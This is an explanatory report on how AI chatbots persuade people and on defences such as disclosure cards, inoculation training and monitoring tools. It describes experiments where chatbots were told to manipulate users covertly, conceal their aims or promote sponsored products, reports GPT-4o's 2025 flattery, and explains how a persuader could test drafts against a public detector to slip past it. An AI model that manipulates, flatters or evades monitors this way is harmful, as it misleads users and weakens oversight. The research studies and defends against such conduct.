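- A warm and articulate AI looks like a trustworthy expert, although it risks nothing by being wrong.
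- People can ask the AI to judge an argument for them, which hands over the checking as well as the research.
- Developers train models on users' preferences, which teaches the models to agree with people, without the usual signs of a flatterer's motive.

Researchers have tested some parts of Maynard's argument. He cites experiments in which fluency made false statements more believable even to people who knew better, and another in which warnings did not remove the effect. He also cites Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that human evaluators sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. His evidence that people stop checking is weaker. A study of 666 people found that frequent AI users scored lower on critical thinking, but he points out that people who think less critically may use AI more.

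Maynard acknowledges that nobody has directly tested the whole hypothesis. He also speculates that sophisticated users might be more vulnerable, because they use AI more, trust themselves to notice errors and are better at inventing reasons for what they already believe. The evidence on people who enjoy effortful thinking is mixed, as described earlier.

In the experiments against debaters, the AI lost its lead when it was limited to human length and speed. Some of the lost advantage could have come from the machine heuristic, because slowing the AI also removed the clearest sign that it was a machine. Nobody had told participants whether their partner was an AI, but its instant replies had probably given it away. The slowed AI was presumably still fluent, but elite debaters are fluent too, so the result is not clear evidence against the hypothesis. Researchers could test this by labeling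 the slow AI as an AI for half the participants.

People could still adapt if Maynard's hypothesis is right. He notes that much of people's vigilance is learned, including their scepticism of advertising, and he expects less of a problem where users get clear feedback on errors, know the subject well or compare several sources. But he doubts whether AI text contains any cue that reliably separates good advice from bad.

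### Voters who ask a chatbot

Perceived neutrality matters most in politics, where people rarely find out that advice was bad. The day before the November 2026 US midterms, McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information. Chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates. A Pew survey cited with the report found that about half of American adults use chatbots, and that about 42% of those users, or roughly a fifth of all adults, search for information with them.

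A voter who gets the wrong polling date will probably find out, but she can judge a slanted recommendation only by what she thinks of the source. She may also not realise she has received political advice. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Jacob Teeny gives the example of someone who asks about dinner and hears that a dish is Kamala Harris's favourite.

Summaries can have a similar effect. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes an experiment in which slanted AI summaries of historical events shifted readers' opinions. Summaries with a conservative slant mainly moved people who already leaned conservative. One of the researchers thought the summaries shifted opinions because few readers knew the events, and that summaries of the attacks of 11 September 2001 probably would not have done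 so.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, measured how much of a chatbot's influence depends on seeming neutral. They recruited 2,144 Americans who each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. A stronger version of the warning also described the possible political loyalties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and showed a photograph of him with a politician from that party. GPT-4.1 then argued for the economists' view over three rounds.

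Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, by 0.93 after the milder warning, and by 0.86 after the stronger one. The stronger warning therefore reduced the effect by 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%). Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34% completely reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22% after the stronger warning.

People who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, which fits Tomaino's finding that people who argue more also resist more. A built-in bias made people engage more when it favoured the other party, though it could have discouraged them. However, GPT-4.1 had instructions to stay truthful, so the warning made people resist largely sound arguments. The experiment can't show whether the warning would also help them spot misleading ones.

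Almost three quarters of the persuasive effect remained after the strongest warning. Perceived neutrality therefore contributes to a chatbot's influence, but probably only a little. It could matter more in daily life, where people choose whether to consult the chatbot at all. The warning also made participants less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again.

### Will people go on seeing chatbots as neutral?

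In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, run in December 2025 and January 2026, most people who had read no warning had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's political bias. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it favoured the other side. The warnings raised this suspicion in both parties until the gap between them was no longer significant. Many people's impression that ChatGPT is neutral may therefore last only until someone they listen to attacks it. Such attacks are becoming more common. President Trump has issued an executive order against "woke" AI in government, and some left-wing organisers have called on people to quit ChatGPT over political donations by AI companies and their executives.

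Partisan branding could also make people less careful. Both warnings linked ChatGPT to the party that the participant opposed. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test a chatbot that openly supports the participant's own party. Such a chatbot might lose its reputation for neutrality but be trusted more as an ally.

Advertising would give users a visible reason to doubt a chatbot's motives, as it does for readers of a magazine that reviews its advertisers' products. According to the change-of-meaning principle, users will discount a recommendation they see as a paid placement. But if a company clearly labels some recommendations as advertisements, users may assume that everything else is impartial. Tomaino studies how consumers react to advertising on AI platforms, but his work on argument does not cover advertising.

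Experience alone could raise or lower people's trust in AI. Ballot and colleagues suspect that disappointing experiences, bad press and low-quality AI content had made people more wary by the time of their study. That would help explain why an AI label reduced persuasion in their study but made no difference in Boissin's earlier one. This trend is a guess from two studies, which also covered different subjects. Experience could also raise trust. Costello and colleagues found that trust in AI was higher afterward among people whom an AI had argued into a conspiracy theory than among those it had argued out of one. A user who never learns the truth may count such a conversation as a good experience.

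Ballot and colleagues call for surveys that track how people's perceptions of AI change over several years. A single question about trust would not be enough, because trust can fall when people think chatbots make too many mistakes, even if they still believe chatbots don't take sides.

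## Can warnings, training and software speed up resistance?

People may take years to become wary of a misleading chatbot if they learn only from their own mistakes. A disclosure could reveal the chatbot's aim at once. Training could teach people about persuasive tactics before they encounter them, and software could monitor conversations and warn people during them. In experiments, at least one version of each has made AI less persuasive within a single sitting. Researchers know much less about whether the protection lasts.

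### What a disclosure has to tell people

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment in which 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label. A second saw a card and a banner saying that the content was AI-generated. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which named the position it would defend and told it to persuade with facts and evidence while hiding that it was trying to persuade. The chatbot was not told which group a person was in, so it could not adapt to the disclosure.

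Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, by 13.1 with the AI label, and by 6.3 when people also saw the instructions. The label alone probably failed because it gave people no new information. In every group, 98–99% knew they had talked to an AI, and nearly 30% of those who saw no label later remembered seeing one. People who saw the instructions argued back more and were afterwards more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, as the change-of-meaning principle predicts.

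Two other experiments from 2026 seem to disagree. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had people choose an e-book to keep, with a chatbot's help. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored" and told the chatbot to promote them. Without disclosure, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book. With a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels on the books, 55.5% did, a difference that could be due to chance. About 20% would have picked a sponsored book anyway. Among the rest, the share persuaded fell only from about 52% to 44%.

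In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had an AI argue against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Belief fell by 10.9 points in the ordinary version and by 9.1 when people heard beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, a difference that could be due to chance.

| Experiment | What people learned | Effect without disclosure | Effect with disclosure | Reduction |
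|---|---|---|---|---|
| British policies | The chatbot is an AI | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | None |
| British policies | The chatbot is an AI, and these are its instructions | 12.6 points | 6.3 points | 50% |
| E-books | Which books the chatbot is promoting | 41 percentage points above chance | 36 percentage points above chance | 14% |
| Conspiracy theories | The AI will try to change their minds | 10.9 points | 9.1 points | 17% |

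The experiments conflict less than they seem to. The AI's effect was smaller whenever its aim was disclosed, and in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a warning about ChatGPT's political bias reduced its effect by 28%. The two smallest reductions are also imprecise. Given the published margins of error, the "Sponsored" labels could have done anything from reducing the effect by 12 points to increasing it by 1. The conspiracy study could reliably detect only a difference of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the AI's whole effect. Costello and colleagues estimate a 97% or higher chance that at least half of the effect remained after the announcement. The announcement therefore probably worked less well than the British card, but it may have removed a quarter of the effect.

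The content of the disclosures probably explains part of the difference. The British card revealed an order to conceal, which is evidence of bad faith. The people with conspiracy beliefs learned only that the AI would argue with them, which they would have noticed in its first reply. Shoppers learned that a seller was promoting some of its products, which they may expect of any seller. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested their card only as a whole, so they can't tell which part of it mattered.

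Resistance also depends on the topic. Someone choosing between unfamiliar novels has few grounds for rejecting the promoted one and loses little by taking it, whereas voters asked about a tax can usually think of an objection once they have a reason to look for one.

Accurate arguments may also survive disclosure better. When Costello and colleagues told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning, belief in the conspiracy theories fell by only 3.8 points, so most of the effect seems to have come from evidence. A document that disproves a theory still disproves it when the person presenting it wants to change your mind. The British chatbot also argued with facts, but most policies have reasonable arguments on both sides, and people who learn they are hearing only one side have good reason to withhold agreement. This explanation is plausible but untested. A direct test would attach the same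 disclosure to honest and misleading chatbots arguing about the same subject.

### What European law requires

The European Union has mainly chosen the kind of disclosure that made no difference in the British experiment. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person (European Commission, *Article 50*). According to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*, companies should interpret this exception narrowly.

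Providers must also mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text so that others can detect it. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm briefing. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, another firm's summary, describes other parts of the article, which cover deepfakes, text on matters of public interest, and systems that recognise emotions.

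Article 50 does not require a chatbot to reveal the goals its operator has given it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from a separate EU regulation on political advertising. That regulation requires advertisements to name their sponsors and explain how they target people, but it does not cover chatbots.

An AI label could still be useful when people can't otherwise tell that a voice on the telephone is cloned or that a comment in a social media feed was written by AI. The British experiment did not test such cases. But the rule took effect more than three and a half years after ChatGPT became available, and nearly everyone in that experiment recognised a chatbot without help.

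Disclosing an AI's instructions should work as well with next year's model as with this year's, because it doesn't rely on cues in the text. But it does rely on the operator's honesty. A campaign could show users one set of instructions and give the model another, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Some persuasion also doesn't come from instructions. GPT-4o's flattery in 2025 seems to have come largely from training, so a card quoting its instructions might have looked harmless.

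They also warn that the effect may weaken as people get used to the disclosure. Their participants saw one card before one conversation, but people who see the same card every day may soon stop reading it.

### Inoculation and how long it lasts

The psychologist William McGuire proposed inoculating people against persuasion in 1961, by analogy with vaccines. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) describes the method's two parts. People first have to feel that their view is open to attack, which motivates them to defend it. They then practise answering a weakened version of the attack. Giving people more reasons for what they already believe protects them less, because they never meet the opposing argument.

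To inoculate someone against a shopping chatbot, a teacher might show him a conversation in which the chatbot praises his taste and then recommends an overpriced hotel. The teacher would explain that the praise isn't evidence that the hotel is good, and ask him to find the same tactic in another conversation.

A 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains found that inoculation also protected people against arguments it had not covered. This is encouraging because an AI can always find another argument. The finding is weaker evidence that resistance to one model's style would carry over to a model that persuades differently.

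Inoculation can also reach people quickly. In a field experiment published in 2022, Roozenbeek and colleagues ran 90-second videos as YouTube ads, which about 5.4 million people saw. The videos showed mild examples of emotional language, false choices and scapegoating. Viewers became better at identifying these tactics. Each view cost about five cents, so showing a video once to 50 million people would cost $2.5 million.

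But identifying a tactic is only a step towards resisting it. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites five studies with 7,286 people in which inoculation against emotional manipulation made participants better at spotting it. They became better at telling true from false only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

The protection also fades. The vaccine misinformation game that Maertens and colleagues tested allows a rough estimate of how fast, since its effect on discernment was 0.76 standard deviations in the first ten days and 0.28 in the next ten. If protection shrinks by the same proportion every day, the amount left after t days is

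P(t) = P(0) × 2^(−t/h)

where h is the half-life, the time in which half the protection disappears. The two test periods are ten days apart, so

h = 10 × ln 2 / ln(0.76/0.28) ≈ 7 days

With a half-life of a week, about 5% of the protection would remain after a month. The measurements are so imprecise that the true half-life could be much longer, and the effect of a video may wear off at a different rate from that of a game. People who played the game twice kept more of the benefit, which suggests that reminders help.

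If the effect of the YouTube videos faded as quickly, a country might need to repeat them every ten days. For 50 million people, that would cost about $90 million a year, which a rich country could afford. Getting people to pay attention to a similar video 36 times a year would be harder.

Komissarov, who teaches courses on using AI, doubts that short videos are enough. In his account, students start out enthusiastic and learn which answers to accept and which to check only after an AI mistake embarrasses them. He thinks being fooled teaches more than a lecture about AI errors. His evidence is informal observation of his own students, but the idea fits the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which people learned to distrust a bad adviser only when they saw the right answers. In a course, students can find out about a chatbot's mistake within minutes, which often doesn't happen in daily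 life.

### Playing the part of a model in training

*Train Yourself as an LLM* reports an experiment in which 141 Americans spent about 15 minutes acting as a language model. They first guessed the next word in a text, then copied the style of sample answers, and finally judged which of two answers would earn the higher reward. Some examples showed how a model appeals to emotion, tailors a message to its reader or picks up stereotypes. A comparison group of 133 people watched a video on the history of AI.

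Everyone then talked to an AI agent. It asked some participants for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money from others by any means without naming a cause, and recommended hotels to the rest while giving some hotels priority. People who had done the training had 42% lower odds of being persuaded (95% interval 4% to 65%). If half of an untrained group were persuaded, about 37% of a trained group would be. No real money changed hands, although participants were supposed to act as if it did.

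Trained participants were persuaded less often in all three situations, including by the charity, so the study does not show that training improved discernment. The paper acknowledges that this looks like general resistance, but also points to more hopeful signs. Among those who agreed to pay, trained participants gave more on average to the charity ($72 compared with $63) and less to the unexplained request ($43 compared with $61). However, only about a third of the untrained group paid the unexplained request, so the $61 average is based on roughly a dozen people.

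Trained participants also rated the hotel agent as more truthful, which the paper takes as a sign that they could recognise an ethical recommendation. But the higher rating may have been a mistake, because the paper's own analysis found that the hotel agent often used slanted information and claims of scarcity.

It is also unclear which parts of the training a shorter or better course should keep. The training raised people's scores on a questionnaire about understanding AI, but those scores did not predict who resisted the persuader. Participants met the persuader almost immediately after the course, so the study can't show whether the training would still help a week later.

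### Software that watches the conversation

Software can give a warning at the moment people need it, so they don't have to remember a lesson. AI Watchdog, a prototype from the MIT Media Lab, appears as a cartoon dog beside the chat. After each reply, a separate AI model compares the exchange with descriptions of five tactics: flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human experiences, introducing a subject the user never raised, and encouraging something harmful. If the model finds one, the dog barks, names the suspected tactic and asks the user a question about the chatbot's reply.

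Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested it on 150 people, who used GPT-4o to plan a trip to Paris and prepare a presentation. The researchers had told GPT-4o to use one of the tactics in 10 of its 28 replies. They counted how often people followed the recommendations that came with these tactics.

| Protection (30 people each) | Followed the recommendations |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing on the tactics beforehand | 60.0% |
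| Briefing, plus writing an example | 59.3% |
| Warnings that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warnings that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warnings had a statistically significant effect. Half of the unprotected group chose a recommended hotel that had worse ratings and a higher price than its neighbour, but only 13% of those with dismissable warnings did. The two briefings are a small test of inoculation against an AI persuader, and their results are promising but inconclusive.

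Requiring a written reply did not seem to help, perhaps because it took attention away from the recommendation. The warnings also changed people's choices without making them better at recognising manipulation. Participants could flag any suspicious message, but 80% never flagged any of the ten manipulative replies. They may have been relying on the dog, in which case they would lose the protection when they used a chatbot without it.

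A second tool, DISARM, had a larger effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from an AI that was secretly pursuing a harmful aim, such as steering them towards risky financial decisions. After the AI's third reply, half of them saw a notice that it could be manipulative, and from then on they also saw small tags on replies that used emotional, social or cognitive pressure. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic and suggested what hidden aim it might serve. People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the AI's aim without the tool and 3.3 points with it.

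Before each reply, the AI wrote down which tactic it would use, and DISARM read that plan. An independent product would not have access to it. When the researchers tried to detect tactics from the text alone, the software's agreement with two human judges was close to chance (0.01 to 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The judges agreed with each other only moderately (0.35 to 0.49). The experiment therefore shows how useful accurate warnings could be, but not that software can produce them without seeing the AI's plan.

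Human judges agreed much more in the AI Watchdog study (0.78), probably because GPT-4o was instructed to make each tactic obvious. In ordinary conversation, reasonable people may disagree about whether a compliment is kindness or flattery, and a better detector would not settle the question.

Like the British card, DISARM drew on what the system had planned or been told to do. A monitor may therefore learn more from seeing a chatbot's instructions than from analyzing its replies more cleverly, but the company running the chatbot would have to grant access.

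### False alarms and ignored warnings

In the group with dismissable warnings, AI Watchdog missed an average of 1.3 of the 10 manipulative replies and raised 4.1 false alarms on the 18 ordinary ones, so about two thirds of its warnings were correct. This count assumes that GPT-4o followed the researchers' script, which it did not always do, but human judges found manipulation in only 2% of the supposedly ordinary replies they checked.

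As with cloned voices, false alarms would far outnumber correct warnings where manipulation is rare. If 10 replies in 1,000 were manipulative, the tool would catch about 9 and raise about 220 false alarms, so only 4% of its warnings would be correct. Manipulation may be more common, since the DarkBench benchmark found such tactics in roughly half of its conversations with 14 AI models. But people would probably tire of warnings in half of their conversations too.

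In computer security research cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people responded less to repeated warnings as they grew used to them, although changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline. DISARM's designers tried to avoid this problem. Their interviews with 12 people showed that a permanent panel listing every tactic overwhelmed users, so the final version interrupts only once and leaves the details for anyone who wants them.

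Neither tool has been tested for longer than one session. Some of the effect could come from novelty, since few people have seen a cartoon dog bark warnings about a chatbot before. A user who has checked twenty warnings and found nineteen mistaken may sensibly ignore the next one, which helps the persuader if that warning is correct.

DISARM's participants, by contrast, received warnings based on the AI's actual plans. All of them were talking to a manipulative AI, so the study can't show how a false warning about an honest adviser would affect people's trust in that adviser.

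### Can defensive AI improve as fast as the persuader?

A monitor can use a newer model as soon as one is available, so general progress in AI should help both sides. Monitors are most likely to benefit in checking facts, because a more capable model would probably find more of the errors. In the earlier conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, a second AI that rebutted the first one's false claims brought belief below its starting level.

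Persuaders have more of an advantage against software that detects their tactics. The operator of a persuasive AI can test each draft on a public detector and send only the drafts that pass. The operator may also know the user's history, while the detector has only the current conversation. AI Watchdog uses a model that anyone can download, so that a later version could run on the user's device. This would protect privacy, but models small enough for a laptop are usually weaker than the ones they would monitor.

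Hiding also makes the persuader less effective, though. When Salvi and colleagues told the shopping chatbot to conceal its intentions, people's score for detecting the promoted books fell from 18% to 10%, but the share who chose a sponsored book also fell, from 61% to 41%. That halved the chatbot's effect above chance. If detectors also lead persuaders to hide their intentions, a tool that catches only crude tactics could still protect people by pushing persuaders towards subtler, less effective ones.

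Flagging persuasion tactics would help less against an AI that persuades mainly by supplying a lot of information, as the most successful political chatbots seem to do, because a list of accurate facts may contain no tactic to flag. Software could instead look for what the list leaves out and show the user the best case for the other side. That software would itself be an AI persuader, so users would again have to decide how far to trust it.

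### Who would install it, and why trust it?

The people who most need monitoring software may well be the least likely to look for it, because someone who doesn't suspect that a chatbot is influencing them has little reason to install it. In the AI Watchdog experiment, participants who trusted AI more followed the slanted recommendations more often and noticed less manipulation. The researchers measured trust after the conversation, though, so the conversation may have partly shaped it.

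If few people installed a warning tool, most of the population would be no better protected. In the experiment, the dismissable warnings reduced compliance by about a quarter. If 10% of users installed such a tool and it worked as well for them, compliance across all users would fall by only about 2.5%.

Makers of browsers and phones could reach far more people by switching a monitor on by default, as they do with filters for dangerous websites. But several of the largest also sell AI assistants and may be reluctant to warn people about their own products. Schools, employers and consumer groups have less of a conflict of interest, but they also have less control over the devices people use at home.

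A monitor also has to read everything its user writes to a chatbot. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of people considered such conversations sensitive. They point out that a monitor could reveal which users are easiest to steer, which a dishonest operator would want to know. Their tool changed people's decisions without making them more aware of manipulation, so a monitor with a different owner could use the same warnings to push users towards a sponsor's products.

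They therefore want independent auditors to examine the monitor as well as the chatbot. Auditing a monitor is in some ways easier, because it has a narrower job. An auditor can give it thousands of conversations whose tactics are already known, count its misses and false alarms, and check whether it is more lenient towards some companies than others. The auditor would have to repeat the test whenever the monitor or the chatbots changed, since a monitor that caught one model's flattery might miss the next one's.

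## Does learned resistance turn into distrust of everything?

People who learn to resist misleading messages may start to reject honest ones as well. Suppose a woman receives 1,000 messages, 50 of them misleading. At first she rejects 60% of the misleading messages and 10% of the honest ones. Then she becomes more suspicious, either because a chatbot cheated her or because she took a course on AI persuasion.

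| | Misleading messages she rejects (of 50) | Honest messages she rejects (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 (60%) | 95 (10%) |
| After | 40 (80%) | 228 (24%) |

She now stops ten more misleading messages and loses 133 more honest ones.

### Telling suspicion from discernment

Psychologists can separate the two with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of judgement that came out of research on radar operators in the Second World War, as Stafford recounts in *Helping people spot misinformation*. Every message seems suspicious to some degree. Misleading messages seem more suspicious on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the woman has to draw a line somewhere and reject everything beyond it. If she becomes more suspicious in general, she moves the line. If she becomes more discerning, the two kinds overlap less. The usual measure of discernment is

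d′ = z(H) − z(F)

- H is the share of misleading messages she rejects.
- F is the share of honest messages she rejects.
- z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

Her d′ is 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53 before the change and 0.84 − (−0.71) = 1.55 after it. She has shifted her threshold but is barely better at telling the messages apart.

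The simple difference between her two rejection rates grows from 50 to 56 points, which looks like an improvement. Maertens and colleagues measured the benefit of their vaccine misinformation game by a similar difference between average ratings, so some of the gain they found may have come from increased suspicion.

### Do inoculation games make people more discerning?

The best-known games that inoculate people against misinformation are *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. In early studies, people rated true and fake news items before and after playing, and trusted the fake items less afterwards. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five of these studies using a signal detection method suited to ratings, which estimates how often a person would rate a randomly chosen true item above a randomly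 chosen fake one. Guessing would score 50%. When the true and fake items were comparable, the games did not raise this score but made people rate all the news as more false.

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* found the same result in its own data. It also raises the possibility that, after the game, players used the rating scale differently but found the news no less believable.

Two apparent successes show why the choice of headlines matters. In the first evaluation of *Bad News*, with about 14,000 players, discernment improved. But Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, point out that the true headlines had been widely reported, so many players already knew they were true, while the researchers had made up the false ones. A study of 1,002 Indians found a larger improvement, of 0.45 standard deviations. All the participants saw one set of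 headlines before the game and a second set afterwards, and the second set may have been easier.

Seabrooke and colleagues gave the Indian headlines to 150 people of Indian nationality and swapped the two sets for half of them. Neither discernment nor suspicion changed detectably. The researchers designed the study to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, so the game could still have a small benefit.

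The two largest reviews contradict each other. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* (2025) combined 30 experiments with 30,530 people and found that inoculation and media literacy training made people more suspicious but no more discerning. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that inoculation games and videos made people more discerning but no more suspicious.

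Stafford notes that the favourable review draws only on experiments by the research group that promotes inoculation. If those experiments share a flaw, such as using fake headlines with clear but unrealistic signs of being false, adding more of them would not correct it. He still regained some confidence that inoculation works, which seems fair given the size and openness of the analysis. But such a flaw would matter a great deal for AI, because people who practise on lurid headlines may get better only at spotting lurid headlines, which would not help them against an AI that writes calmly.

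Feedback and payment may improve discernment, though the evidence on feedback is mixed. In one experiment that Seabrooke and colleagues list, with 2,558 people, some participants played *Bad News* and then did exercises with feedback. They became very slightly more discerning (0.06 standard deviations), and their suspicion rose less than half as much as it did among people who only played the game. This fits the earlier evidence that people need to see the right answers to learn which advice to trust. But the less favourable review found no significant benefit from feedback overall. Only paying people for correct answers made them more discerning without making them stricter. If payment helps, people could probably tell true from false better by making more effort.

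### What people conclude from hearing about AI

Most people were not especially gullible about news to begin with. *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) analyzes 67 papers with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of 303 comparisons. In 203 of them, they made more mistakes by doubting true news than by believing false news, though the difference was slight. Extra suspicion would therefore add to the more common mistake in these studies, which was doubting true news.

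Common remedies for misinformation seem to make people more distrustful in general. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) found in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* that measures such as fact-checking made people believe fewer false claims but also made them more sceptical of true ones.

General warnings about AI may do the same. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) showed some of their 897 Canadian participants a two-minute video about using ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to fake a news story about a court convicting Vladimir Putin of war crimes. Others saw a video about making art with the same tools, or no video. Everyone then judged whether each of eight news items, four real and four AI-generated, showed something that had happened.

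People who had seen the video about fake news had 16% higher odds of calling an item fake than people who had seen no video, whether the item was real or fabricated. They were no better at telling the two apart, and every group did only slightly better than chance. Many who saw the video wrote that they felt scared and no longer knew what to believe. But the increase in odds was small, and a direct comparison of the groups' overall bias towards answering "fake" found no significant difference.

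People who had not known about generative AI before the study were more likely to call news fake than people who had. Suspicion may fade as people become familiar with the technology, which would support the adaptation argument, but the two groups probably differed in other ways too.

People may also become more suspicious of news that conflicts with their politics. Someone who has heard that anything could be fake has a new reason to dismiss news they don't want to believe. Manghi's *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias* reports a small experiment in Rome in which 76 paid participants sorted news items into true and false, first without any mention of AI and later with an AI's estimate of how likely each item was to be true. When participants saw the estimates, they rejected more true news, and their mistakes followed their politics more closely. However, Manghi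 used different items in each phase, always in the same order, so the last set may just have been harder.

### The liar's dividend

A politician caught by a reporter saying something offensive can claim that the story is fake. The liar's dividend, a term from the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, is the benefit liars get when people know that evidence can be faked. In Gabon, a claim that a real video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped set off an attempted coup, according to Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*. They also cite Vaccari and Chadwick's 2020 warning that deepfakes can increase uncertainty and distrust even when they fool nobody.

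Schiff and colleagues measured the dividend in five experiments with 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something embarrassing. In four of the experiments, the politician either said nothing or falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. In one version of the claim, the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more. In the other, the politician blamed political opponents and appealed to supporters.

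Both versions worked against written reports, raising support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations on average. In the first experiment, 44% of people said they would not support a politician who had stayed silent, compared with 32–34% when the politician called the report misinformation. Even supporters of the other party became less hostile. When people in the last experiment were asked directly whether the politician had made the remark, 44% thought so after silence and about 35% after a false claim of misinformation. The earlier experiments, which used vaguer questions, had not shown a clear fall in belief.

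The dividend mostly did not appear when people saw the scandal on video. Three of the four tests found no significant gain. The exception was an appeal to supporters in November 2022, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. By then only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in early 2021, so people may have come to trust video less. But an election had also just taken place, which may have made people more partisan. The tests were run before AI video became cheap and convincing, so the protection that video gave in 2021 may be weaker today.

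Two other results count against the most pessimistic predictions. False claims of misinformation did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence, although few participants trusted the media to begin with. The claims also beat an apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but their 0.06 lead over a plain denial could be due to chance. Politicians denied scandals long before deepfakes, so claiming misinformation may add little to a plain denial. Plain denials may also have become more believable, which the experiments could not test.

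The difference between text and video complicates efforts to expose AI persuasion. When ChatGPT began flattering users excessively in 2025, they exposed it by posting screenshots of their conversations. A screenshot of a chat is essentially text, and anyone can fake one in a minute. A company trying to hide its chatbot's behaviour could claim the screenshots were fake, and some people would believe it. Logs that a third party can verify would be harder to dismiss.

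### When it makes sense to distrust everything

Rejecting every message of some kind can still be the best policy for someone who has no way to tell honest messages from misleading ones. On average, accepting such a message is worth

(1 − q) × G − q × L

where q is the share of messages that are misleading, G is the gain from accepting an honest one and L is the loss from accepting a misleading one. If this is negative, it is better to reject them all. When 5% are misleading, that happens only if a misleading message does more than 19 times as much harm as an honest one does good. When half are misleading, it is enough for the harm to be greater than the good.

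The formula explains why blanket distrust is sensible in some parts of life and foolish in others. Someone who never gives a password to a caller avoids a possible disaster and loses almost nothing, because honest callers rarely need it. But ignoring all medical advice means losing a great deal of good advice to avoid the occasional quack.

It also applies to the woman with 1,000 messages, who can partly tell honest messages from misleading ones. She lost about 13 honest messages for each extra misleading one she stopped, which is worthwhile only if the misleading ones are very harmful. If 500 of her messages had been misleading, the same change would have stopped 100 more misleading messages and only 70 more honest ones. Seabrooke and colleagues expect more scepticism of true news to do net harm because most people see more true news than false. That judgement would have to change if AI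 filled people's feeds with misleading material.

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, takes the case for distrust furthest. It argues that AI will probably become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes, without becoming reliably truthful. If so, the mere prevalence of its arguments weakens the justification for any belief reached through argument. Philosophers call this undercutting defeat. Someone who learns that a thermometer is broken can no longer rely on its reading, even though the reading may be correct. In the same way, feeling convinced would no longer be a reliable sign that a claim is true.

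This is close to the Bayesian argument in the first section, except that doubt about AI arguments would also spread to human ones, because readers often can't tell whether an AI wrote an argument. According to the paper, such systems may also encourage motivated reasoning, since people could always get an excellent case for what they already want to think.

The argument is strongest where people have to take the premises on trust. If a listener can check each step herself, as with a short proof or a sum, the source doesn't matter. The argument also supports ignoring unreliable reasoning, but not believing the opposite of its conclusion. A man who assumes that whatever a chatbot recommends must be bad for him is still letting it influence him, and its operator could steer him by having it recommend the opposite of what the operator wants him to do.

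### The cost of refusing true arguments

Much persuasion is honest, and people lose out when they resist it. Binder argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* (2026) that the easiest way to persuade someone to do something is to find an action that is in their interest and show them the evidence. He thinks most persuasion works this way, but gives no figures. The experiments described earlier partly support his view, because facts seemed to account for much of the persuasion in them.

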